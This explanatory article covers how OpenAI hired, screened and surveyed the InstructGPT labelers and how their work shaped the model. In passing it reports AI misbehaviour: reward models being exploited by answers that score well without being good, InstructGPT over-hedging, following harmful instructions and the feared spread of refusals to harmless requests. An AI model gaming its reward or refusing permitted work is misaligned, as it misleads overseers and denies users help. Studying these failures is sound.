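# The InstructGPT labelers: how OpenAI hired, screened and surveyed them, and what that implied for early ChatGPT

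## What InstructGPT was and what its labelers produced

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by training its older model GPT-3 further on human judgments. About forty contractors, whom OpenAI called labelers, supplied those judgments by writing example answers or ranking answers from the models. OpenAI used the method again for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022 and described as "a sibling model to InstructGPT".

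Most of what the public knows about the labelers' work comes from the research paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI published a shorter announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a few weeks earlier. The paper covers models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). OpenAI describes the models that paying customers received by default from January 2022 as updated versions of those in the paper, trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method.

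### What GPT-3 did with an instruction

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of internet text. A model that does this well can write fluent prose, translate and answer questions, because continuing internet text sometimes requires each of these. But this training doesn't reward the model for doing what a user asks. When a user types an instruction, GPT-3 produces text that would plausibly follow it on a web page, which may well be another instruction.

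The samples in the paper show this. Given a definition of "serendipity" and a request for a sentence using it, GPT-3 produced three new definitions, none of them right, and repeated the request after each one. When given a recipe for stuffed zucchini and a request for a shopping list, it supplied the recipe's missing last step, the baking time. It responded to a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog by writing a series of further story assignments in French.

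Users worked around this by putting several worked examples into the prompt, so that the most likely continuation was also the useful one. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. It took skill and did not always work. OpenAI wanted a model that followed a plain instruction without examples, and built one in three steps.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration is an answer that a labeler writes for the model to imitate. The labelers read each prompt, worked out what its author wanted as best they could, and wrote an answer. They skipped the prompt if the task was very unclear. For the serendipity prompt, the labeler wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." For the recipe, the demonstration is a comma-separated list of nine ingredients.

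OpenAI then continued training GPT-3 on these answers, a procedure called supervised fine-tuning. From this step, the model learned the form of a response, which was to answer the instruction at about the length and in the manner that labelers used.

At the start, OpenAI needed prompts that looked like instructions, but few people sent such prompts to GPT-3, so the labelers wrote prompts as well as answers. They invented some tasks themselves. They based others on uses that companies had named when applying for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which outside developers send text to its models. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeler first turned the applications into vague task descriptions. The labelers also wrote prompts that combined an instruction with several queries and their correct responses.

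OpenAI used this material to train a first InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and put it on the API in January 2021. Customers began typing real instructions into it through the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. For the later datasets, OpenAI took prompts from the Playground, dropped near-duplicates, capped the number from any one user at 200 and removed personal information from the training prompts.

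The final training set for this step holds 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the prompts, or 89%, and API users wrote the other 1,430.

Many of the 11,295 items reuse the same writing, because they come from prompts that had an instruction and several query-response pairs. For example, a labeler might write the instruction "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and add five tweets, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative". OpenAI could turn this into five training items, in each of which the model sees four of the labelled tweets and has to label the remaining one. K pairs yield K items in this way, and Ouyang and colleagues also mention sampling different sets of examples for the same instruction. They do not report how many instructions the labelers wrote, so 11,295 is only an upper limit on that number.

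Labeler-written prompts average 437 tokens, but the answers to them average only 38, and half of those answers are 18 tokens or fewer. User prompts are much shorter, averaging 153 tokens, but labelers wrote longer answers to them, averaging 88. The training and validation demonstrations together total about 620,000 tokens (12,845 × 38 plus 1,533 × 88), perhaps five novels' worth of text, which is very little compared with what GPT-3 had already processed.

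### Rankings and the reward model

In the second step, the labelers judged answers instead of writing them. A labeler saw one prompt with four to nine model outputs, gave each output a quality score from 1 to 7, and answered some yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. The labeler then ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. Most of the outputs came from models that had been through only the first step.

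Every ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, each a judgment that one answer is better than another. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much labelers would like that answer. OpenAI fitted the model only to the order of the answers, so the data were the same whether a labeler preferred an answer because it was kinder or because it was shorter.

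The reward model's score has no natural zero, so OpenAI shifted the scale to make the labelers' own demonstrations average zero. An answer with a positive score therefore scored higher than the average demonstration.

This training set has 33,207 prompts, of which labelers wrote 6,623 and API users 26,584. Each prompt produced between 6 and 36 comparisons, for a total of about 199,000 to 1.2 million before OpenAI discarded the ties. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the comparisons outnumber the prompts by an order of magnitude, which falls within that range.

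### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Strictly, it is the last step of the three-step procedure, though people often use the name for all three. A program drew a prompt, the model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers became more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 such rounds on 31,144 prompts, all from API users, which is roughly eight rounds per prompt.

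Labelers took no part in this step. The reward model scored answers in their place, which pushed the language model towards the kinds of answers labelers had ranked high, including on prompts no labeler had seen.

The labelers' earlier work also entered in a less obvious way. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that the algorithm tried to raise was

r(x, y) − β log [ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

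Here r is the reward model's score, π_RL(y | x) is the probability the model being trained gives to the answer, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability the supervised model from the first step gives to it, and β is a small weight, which OpenAI set at 0.02. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the supervised model. OpenAI added it because a model trained to raise its score can find answers that score well without being good. The comparisons set the direction of training, and the demonstrations shaped the supervised model, which was both the starting point and the reference for the penalty.

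OpenAI found that reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at several academic tests, so it also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, which the labelers had not worked on.

### The data taken together

| Training step | What labelers did | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by API users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Wrote an answer | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
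| Reward model | Ranked 4 to 9 answers | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

This table splits the prompts by who wrote them. Labelers wrote all the demonstrations and made all the rankings, including those for customers' prompts. They wrote 89% of the prompts in the first step, 20% in the second and none in the third, so OpenAI's customers chose more of the topics as training went on.

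Those customers mostly wanted text written for them. In the ranking data, 45.6% of the API prompts asked for open-ended generation (a story, an advertisement, an email), 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for brainstorming and 8.4% were chat. Labelers saw few morally loaded requests. Only 0.9% of the demonstration prompts and 6.9% of the ranking prompts were tagged as sensitive content, meaning anything that could elicit strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political text. Requests for a moral judgment made up 0.3% and 1.1% respectively. Requests for opinionated content were more common, at around 8% in both sets. These percentages are approximate because the tags changed during the project and not every prompt received every tag.

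Nearly all of the data was in English. An automatic language classifier labeled about 96% of it, some 110,000 items, as English, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or higher because the classifier makes mistakes. The rest includes tiny amounts of at least twenty other languages. In one sample, InstructGPT was asked in Swedish for a story about a frog in ancient Greece, and it wrote the story in English but kept the Swedish word for frog, "groda".

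Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took far less computation than training GPT-3 in the first place. The original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations per second). For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning 60, together 1.8% of the original. OpenAI suggested, based on this difference, that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that is right, the labelers taught the model few new skills and had much more influence on which of its existing ways of answering it used by default.

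### The headline result, and who judged it

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Judges preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of cases, and to those of GPT-3 with a helpful few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4%. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt, so this was a reasonably strong baseline. Even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A good prompt improved on plain GPT-3, training on demonstrations improved the results further, and reinforcement learning improved them again.

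OpenAI also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Judges preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of the FLAN and T0 models 78 ± 4% and 79 ± 4% of the time, respectively. By their ratings, a much smaller set of prompts, closer to what customers asked for, improved GPT-3 more than a large set of academic tasks did.

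The labelers OpenAI hired to write the demonstrations and rank the outputs also carried out the main evaluations. The third step trained the model to give answers that labelers were predicted to prefer, and labelers then judged which answers they preferred. This was a fair test of whether the training had hit its target, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but a weaker guide to whether other people would like the answers as much. The labelers had not written the test prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers could misread what a user meant.

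OpenAI also had a separate group, the held-out labelers, compare the models. They came from the same two hiring channels but had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had trained it. The 85% is therefore unlikely to merely reflect the quirks of the original team. It could still reflect tastes common to contractors who find work through those channels, or to anyone paid to judge answers they didn't need themselves.

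Some other measurements did not depend on labelers' preferences. When prompts included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, according to an automatic scoring tool, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which test for social bias by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences.

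## How OpenAI hired the contractors and directed their work

OpenAI hired its labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. Upwork is a freelance marketplace where clients post jobs, choose among the freelancers who apply, and manage them directly. Scale AI is a data-labeling vendor that recruits workers itself and sells their labeling to companies that build AI systems. Ouyang and colleagues name both companies but say little else about either.

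Later press accounts give some idea of what Scale offers. The French news agency AFP reported that Scale's clients include OpenAI, Microsoft and the US Defense Department, and that its subsidiary Outlier lists work for biologists, Malay speakers and programmers. The journalism publication Nieman Lab interviewed a freelance reporter in California who started working for Outlier after seeing a job post in the spring of 2024. She rates chatbot answers against a rubric when she has time, mostly in half-hour blocks. The InstructGPT team, by contrast, consisted of about forty people doing the task full-time, and OpenAI's own researchers trained them and answered their questions.

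### What OpenAI had learned from earlier labelers

OpenAI had trained language models on paid labelers' judgments before InstructGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue a text in a particular style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The summarizing models reused passages of the original, and the researchers called them "smart copiers".

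A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the 2019 labelers had preferred summaries that copied from the source text and had often disagreed with the researchers about which summary was better. The models had learned to write summaries that the labelers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor.

For the 2020 project, OpenAI therefore supervised the labelers much more closely. The researchers recruited from Upwork and from two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. First they compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and drafted instructions for a larger group. New labelers then went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, the labelers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers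 kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

The researchers continued to supervise labelers after training. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare people on the same material and show them where they disagreed. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room or during office hours, and the researchers occasionally discussed disagreements with a labeler over a video call. The researchers fired the lowest performers. They paid labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush.

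On a subset of the comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. A labeler therefore predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher did. OpenAI may not have needed to be so strict about whom it kept, since the reward model did not improve when Stiennon and colleagues left out the data from workers with poorer agreement.

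The researchers had defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired labelers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves, so high agreement made sense as a goal. But they warned that researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, they wrote, developers should hire labelers from the groups that the technology affects. Partly for this reason, they surveyed their own labelers' demographics. InstructGPT was meant to answer almost any kind of request, including some on controversial subjects, so the warning applied to at least some of its work.

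### A small team in close contact

Four of the 2020 researchers also worked on InstructGPT, and they kept much of the earlier method. OpenAI again used Upwork and Scale, though Ouyang and colleagues don't mention Lionbridge. In the 2022 paper, they thank 39 different labelers by name. Six of those names are also among the 36 in the 2020 paper, so at least 15% of the people on the later list had already worked on summarization for OpenAI. The 39 names fit the figure of "about 40" contractors but don't confirm it, because the list may include some of the held-out labelers.

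OpenAI deliberately kept the team small because, according to Ouyang and colleagues, it is easier to communicate closely with a small group of contractors who do the task full-time. Spreading the work over hundreds of people would have brought in more points of view, but the researchers would have had to explain a complicated and changing task to all of them. The 2019 project had run into problems because labelers and researchers had different ideas of quality.

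OpenAI trained new labelers for the project during onboarding. They worked from detailed written instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They scored and ranked outputs on a website that the researchers also used to label data.

The chat room probably mattered more than its brief mention in the paper suggests. Written instructions can't anticipate every prompt, so when labelers met an edge case, a researcher told them how to treat it. OpenAI collected rankings for 33,207 prompts to train the reward model and 17,887 to check it. If forty people split these equally and each prompt was ranked once, each person ranked about 1,280. One answer about, say, a request for a cruel joke could therefore affect every similar case that came up afterwards.

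Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the models are aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the labelers', since the researchers wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases. They add that the labelers were paid by the people they gave their preferences to, and that nobody yet knew how much different instructions would change the model. Held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training labelers did, but both groups probably judged the outputs by the same written instructions, which would account for some of their agreement.

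Labelers also couldn't see where a customer would use an answer or who would read it, though this information would have helped. The researchers generally told them to skip evaluations that required expertise they didn't have. For simple instructions in a language they didn't speak, labelers sometimes used a translation service.

### The written instructions

The researchers revised the instructions throughout the project. They corrected confusing or inconsistent passages, changed the questions on the form, and got a clearer idea of what they wanted to measure. The excerpt in the paper comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, in which labelers judged the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues only briefly describe the training version, which put the criteria in a different order.

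In the final version of the instructions, the labelers' job was to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. The researchers defined each of these three terms and gave examples.

A **helpful** output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user asked it badly, and it doesn't ramble. It doesn't assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" means the American president. If the instruction is too confusing, the model should ask for clarification and explain what is confusing. It should also avoid making up context unless the task requires it. In a polite reply to an email, for example, the model shouldn't invent the excuse that the user is busy now but free next weekend, but an email to Socrates requires some invention.

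A **truthful** output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A truthful summary uses only information from the original text. In the other example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. She never did, so the researchers told labelers that the model should reject the premise and that "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer.

A **harmless** output doesn't harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment, or the institutions and resources that human wellbeing depends on. The examples are narrower than this and include treating people with respect and not denigrating groups, threatening anyone, giving bad real-world advice, promoting crime, or producing sexual or violent content that the user hasn't asked for.

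These criteria can conflict, so the researchers also gave labelers a rule for trade-offs. For most tasks, labelers had to rank a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They had to do the opposite if all of the following held:

- one output was much more helpful than the other;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task did not seem to belong to a "high stakes" domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

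Suppose a user asks for ideas for a children's party. One answer has ten good ideas but gets the origin of a game slightly wrong, while the other has two dull ideas and no mistakes. Under this rule, the first answer ranks higher. If the user instead asks how to treat a child's fever, and the fuller answer has a small mistake, the less helpful but accurate answer ranks higher because this is medical advice.

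When two outputs were about equally helpful but had different faults, such as a false claim in one and an insult in the other, labelers had to decide which was more likely to harm the people most affected by the task. If they couldn't tell, they were to mark a tie. For borderline cases, the researchers suggested asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help, and they told labelers to use their best judgment.

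The researchers did not define "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful", and with the question about the customer assistant they invited labelers to consult their own taste. The instructions settled many cases, but the close ones depended on who was ranking. Even in those, the researchers had asked labelers to judge as someone dealing with customer service, and a person might want something quite different from a novelist or a friend than from a customer assistant.

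For a separate test of toxicity, labelers saw the start of a sentence, often an offensive one, and several continuations by models that had been told to be respectful. They rated how toxic and how plausible each continuation was, and then ranked them. If all the continuations were plausible, labelers were supposed to rank a slightly less toxic one higher even if it was slightly less natural. The instructions introduce the plausibility rating as a scale from 0 to 2 but then explain what scores of 1, 4 and 7 mean.

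### The order of priorities in training and evaluation

OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations are "what we really care about". Putting them first during training would have required design decisions that the researchers wanted to postpone, especially about when a model should refuse a request. An answer that is dangerous in one application can be fine in another, so they thought developers should probably be able to adjust what a model refuses. They also worried that a model trained to refuse some requests would start refusing harmless ones.

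As a result, InstructGPT usually followed instructions, even when this could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When both were told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT gave more toxic answers than GPT-3 models of the same size. A labeler who puts helpfulness first would be inclined to reward such obedience, though no experiment compared models trained under the two orders of priority.

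The change of order also makes the headline result somewhat more impressive. When labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of cases, they were applying stricter standards of truth and harm than those used for its training data. But the order matters only when the criteria conflict, and for many requests, such as a story about a bear at the beach, the most helpful answer is also truthful and harmless. Training for helpfulness also didn't make the models generally less accurate. On tasks where the answer should rely only on the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

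### Why OpenAI dropped the label "potentially harmful"

Early in the project, labelers also marked whether each output was "potentially harmful". The researchers stopped asking because labelers had to speculate too much about how someone would use the output. A page of insults would do harm if a public chatbot produced it, but it could be useful to a developer who needs examples to train a toxicity detector. The prompts came from the Playground rather than from finished products, so labelers often had no real use to consider.

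The researchers replaced this question with more specific ones. Labelers marked whether an output contained sexual or violent content, whether it denigrated a protected class, and whether it would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. They could answer most of these from the text alone. For the customer assistant question, they imagined the same context for every prompt, which made up for not knowing the real one.

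This made the labels easier to give, but they were not very informative about harm. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 at following instructions, not making things up and responding appropriately for a customer assistant. The other categories, including sexual content, violent content and denigration, came up too rarely in customers' prompts to show statistically significant differences between the models. OpenAI had chosen its labelers partly by testing how well they recognized sensitive content, but most of their work gave them little chance to use this skill.

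Labelers still had to do some speculating in the final evaluations. They had to consider harm when they ranked outputs, and sometimes to guess which of two outputs would hurt people more. This is easier than judging one output alone because it requires only a comparison and labelers could declare a tie, but the answer still depends on what happens to the text afterwards.

### How an instruction may have reached the model

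InstructGPT hedges too much, a habit that Ouyang and colleagues say may have started with their own instructions to the labelers. When asked a simple question, it sometimes replies that there is no single answer and lists several possibilities, even when one is clearly right.

For instance, the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, because it depends on the size, weight and density of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin, the speed of the ball and the distance between them. It then offered some likely outcomes, which ranged from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers comment that the pumpkin would probably explode. (GPT-3 had answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet, so the hedging was still an improvement.)

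The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, that is, admitting what one doesn't know. If they are right, labelers ranked cautious answers above confident ones, the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher, and reinforcement learning then trained InstructGPT to hedge.

The instruction was reasonable, but rankings don't record why labelers preferred one answer to another. Even if labelers rewarded caution mostly on uncertain questions, a reward model could learn the simpler pattern that cautious wording scores well. Something similar could happen with any instruction about style.

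This remains a guess, as the researchers say. They didn't train a second model without the instruction, and hedging could have other causes, such as the labelers' own preference for careful answers. The published excerpt doesn't mention epistemic humility, and its one remark about vague answers, in the Hillary Clinton example, warns against them.

A second failure was accepting false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that there was no clear answer but many theories, and described several. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers in the final evaluations that a model should refute a false premise. They suspect that InstructGPT didn't learn to do so because its training data had few prompts of this kind. Instructions to labelers can affect the model only through the answers they write or rank, so a rule about false premises has little effect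 if hardly any prompts contain one. For both failures, Ouyang and colleagues propose finding prompts that make the model fail and adding them to the training data.

### What the labelers thought of the job

OpenAI sent its labelers a survey about the work along with a voluntary, anonymous one about their demographics. Nineteen people replied. The paper gives percentages, which convert to the following numbers of people:

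| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions made clear what I was supposed to do | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| I was paid fairly | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall, I'm glad I did this task | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

No respondent chose "strongly disagree" for any statement. Asked whether their pay was fair, 47.4% strongly agreed and 42.1% agreed. The most common complaint was repetition, which 31.6% reported. Ouyang and colleagues write that labelers appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were, which suggests that the close contact suited at least some of the workers too.

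These are good results, but they come from fewer than half of a team of about forty. Seventeen people called the pay fair. Across the whole team, the share could range from 43% (17 out of 40), if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, to 95% (38 out of 40), if they all agreed. The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range, but people who are content with a job are often more willing to fill in a survey about it, and anyone who had already left may not have received one.

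The respondents were also answering the company that paid them and might hire them again. Anonymity makes it easier to be candid, though less so in a group of forty people who talk to the researchers regularly. If labelers gave their nationality and age on the same form as their opinion of the pay, a researcher could have guessed who some of them were. The survey is decent evidence that the people who replied were not widely discontented. It is weaker evidence about how fair the pay was, since that depends on what else a person could earn, which varies widely between countries.

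### Pay, hours and other gaps

The InstructGPT paper's account of hiring and its appendix on the labelers don't give a wage. Stiennon and colleagues say they paid by the hour in 2020 but don't say how much, and it's unclear whether OpenAI used the same arrangement for InstructGPT. A labeler's own record of the rate would be more useful here than the survey.

Pay figures from other projects can't fill this gap. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) covers a separate group of outsourced workers, who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. The freelancer whom Nieman Lab interviewed earned $17 to $20 an hour on most of her Outlier projects, and AFP found Outlier advertising $30 to $50 an hour for specialists. These rates are from later years and for different work, and they mainly show how widely pay varies across the industry and even within one company.

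Ouyang and colleagues don't report the labelers' hours either, beyond saying that they worked full-time. If ranking the outputs for one prompt took ten minutes, which is only a guess, the 51,094 prompts would have taken about 8,500 hours, or a little over five 40-hour weeks for each of forty people. Writing demonstrations and evaluating the finished models took additional time. The summarization project had also taken thousands of hours of labelers' time.

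Ouyang and colleagues also don't break the team down by vendor, so it's impossible to tell whether most labelers were freelancers OpenAI picked individually or workers Scale supplied. This matters for explaining the team's make-up, because if Scale supplied most of them, it had already made part of the selection. Ouyang and colleagues say that the labelers mostly lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, but they give no count by country. They also don't say how many candidates OpenAI considered, so the share who passed the screening test is unknown.

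## The screening test

OpenAI tested candidates before letting them produce training data. Its earlier labelers had compared summaries, which rarely involve sensitive topics, but InstructGPT's customers could write prompts about anything. So Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers. Candidates did three exercises and answered one question about themselves.

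| Criterion | What the candidate did | How the researchers scored it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Marked which prompts and answers were sensitive | Agreement rate with the researchers | 75% |
| Ranking | Ranked several model answers to a prompt by quality | Agreement rate with the researchers | 75% |
| Demonstrations | Wrote answers to sensitive prompts | Average rating from 1 to 7 | 6 |
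| Self-report | Named topics or cultural groups they could judge | No score | None |

An agreement rate is the share of items on which two people give the same judgment. The researchers used the soft cutoffs to guide selection, not as strict pass marks. Ouyang and colleagues don't disclose how many items each exercise had or how candidates scored, so the calculations in this section use invented test sizes.

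### Flagging sensitive content

The researchers put together a set of prompts and answers, some of them sensitive, and labeled it themselves. Candidates then labeled the same material, and the researchers measured how often the two sets of labels matched.

OpenAI defined sensitive content by the feelings a text could provoke, so the definition includes much that is harmless. For example, a question about abortion law is political and upsets many people, but a balanced answer to it harms nobody. The exercise therefore tested whether candidates noticed that a subject was sensitive, and they could do well at this without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The definition doesn't specify whose feelings count, so the researchers decided this themselves when they made the labels used to score candidates.

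An agreement rate can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose the researchers label 20 of 100 items as sensitive. A candidate who flags nothing agrees with them on the other 80 and scores 80%, above the cutoff, despite missing every sensitive item.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two people would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

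κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, the researchers call 80% of the items harmless and the candidate calls all of them harmless, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0.

Two other imaginary candidates show how much the plain agreement rate can hide:

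| Candidate | Sensitive items caught, of 20 | Harmless items flagged, of 80 | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Makes mistakes both ways | 15 | 15 | 80% | 0.47 |
| Overcautious | 20 | 26 | 74% | 0.45 |

The overcautious candidate catches every sensitive item but scores just below the cutoff, while the candidate who flags nothing passes. Most employers would probably prefer the overcautious candidate for a job that involves noticing harm.

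OpenAI may have avoided this problem by including more sensitive items. A labeler who flags nothing scores only 50% if half of the items are sensitive, and reaches a 75% cutoff only if a quarter or fewer are. The written demonstrations were a second safeguard. Someone who doesn't notice that a prompt is sensitive will probably answer it clumsily, and the researchers would have rated that answer low.

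### Ranking answers

For the second exercise, the researchers took prompts that customers had sent to the API and several model-generated answers to each. Candidates ranked the answers by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. The exercise was close to the job itself, and most of the prompts may not have been sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues mention that the labeling task came with detailed instructions, so a candidate's score partly reflected how well they could apply someone else's rules.

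A 75% cutoff is rather demanding for a task like this. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the test prompts were about as hard as the comparisons in that project, candidates had to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers had agreed among themselves. The test prompts may have been easier, since people who write a test often choose items with a fairly clear answer.

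Luck also matters on a short test. As another illustration, suppose the test has 50 independent items, so that a candidate needs 38 matches to reach 75%. A candidate's true agreement p is the share of items on which they would match the researchers if the test went on forever. The chance of reaching the cutoff is

P(pass) = Σ C(50, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 38 to k = 50,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 50. For a candidate whose true agreement is 70%, the result is about 22%. For one at 80%, it is about 81%. If fifty candidates of each kind took the test, about 11 of the weaker ones and 41 of the stronger ones would pass, so roughly a fifth of those who passed would fall short of the standard. With 200 items the chances become 7% and 97%, which is much better, but the researchers would have had to label four times as much material and candidates would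 have spent four times as long on it.

Real rankings are noisier than this because the comparisons aren't independent. A ranking of five answers contains ten pairs, so 50 comparisons could come from only five prompts, and a candidate who misunderstood one prompt could lose several points at once. When training the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking were strongly correlated.

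Using two cutoffs together screens out more weak candidates, but also more strong ones. If the flagging exercise also had 50 items and luck on the two exercises was independent, about 5% of the 70% candidates would pass both, but only 66% of the 80% candidates would. By applying the cutoffs strictly, OpenAI would have turned away about a third of the people it wanted, which is a good reason to treat 75% as a guide and look at the rest of a candidate's work.

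### Writing answers to sensitive prompts

The third exercise used a small set of sensitive prompts that required nuance to answer appropriately. Candidates wrote a demonstration for each one. The researchers rated every demonstration from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings into a "demonstration score".

An average of 6 leaves little room for a bad answer. Over ten prompts, for example, a candidate could lose at most ten points, and a single answer rated 1 would use up six of them. A candidate might pass the flagging exercise by giving the same response to everything, but could not pass this one that way. This exercise was also the most direct test of a skill labelers needed, since writing demonstrations was half their job.

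The scores still depended on the researchers' idea of an appropriate answer. It's unclear how they rated a polite refusal, because they had put off deciding when the model should refuse. They probably also gave higher ratings for fluent English, so a candidate who understood why a prompt was sensitive but wrote stiffly could have scored lower than a better writer who understood it less well.

### Naming topics and cultural groups

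Finally, OpenAI asked candidates, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" The researchers wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content in a broad range of areas.

Unlike the others, this criterion concerns the team as a whole. A candidate who knows which words are insulting in Bangladesh is very useful to a team where nobody else does, but adds little if five people already do. The value of a candidate's answer therefore depended on whom else OpenAI hired, which is probably why this criterion had no cutoff.

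The self-assessment was also the easiest criterion to satisfy without having the skill. People can feel comfortable judging speech about a group and still be bad at it, and applicants had a reason to name many groups. Ouyang and colleagues don't describe any check on the answers. The flagging exercise could reveal some exaggeration, but only about groups that the researchers understood well enough to label the speech correctly themselves.

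Even accurate knowledge of a group helped only if the labeler who had it received prompts about that group. Usually only one labeler ranked the answers to a given prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues mention no system for sending prompts about a group to the labelers who had named it. Labelers could skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, but a labeler who didn't recognize an insult would have no reason to skip the prompt.

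The researchers chose people who did well on all four criteria. Because the self-report had no objective score, they made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized data. Without names, they were less likely to favor a gender or an ethnicity, deliberately or not. But the anonymity was incomplete if candidates tended to name their own culture in the last question. Someone who read that a candidate was comfortable judging speech about Filipinos might well guess that the candidate was Filipino.

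### Why OpenAI didn't hire by demographic group

Ouyang and colleagues write that they asked the question about topics and cultural groups because they couldn't hire contractors on demographic criteria "for legal reasons". Hiring members of many groups would have been the obvious way to get a team that understands those groups. They don't name a law, so the American rules discussed next are an inference about what they may have had in mind.

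Title VII of the U.S. Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It protects employees, but Tarantolo (2006) notes in *From Employment to Contract* that many independent contractors fall outside it. OpenAI calls its labelers contractors, so Title VII may not have covered them.

A more likely candidate is Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone within the jurisdiction of the United States the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". According to the Congressional Research Service's *42 U.S.C. § 1981’s Contract Clause* (2023), it covers both private and government contracts, and the Supreme Court has held that white people can sue under it too. A company that turned down a white contractor to balance its team could therefore face a claim, just as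 it could for turning down a Black one. The person suing has to show that the company discriminated intentionally and that they would not have lost the contract but for their race. Intent would be easy to prove against a company that had openly reserved places by race.

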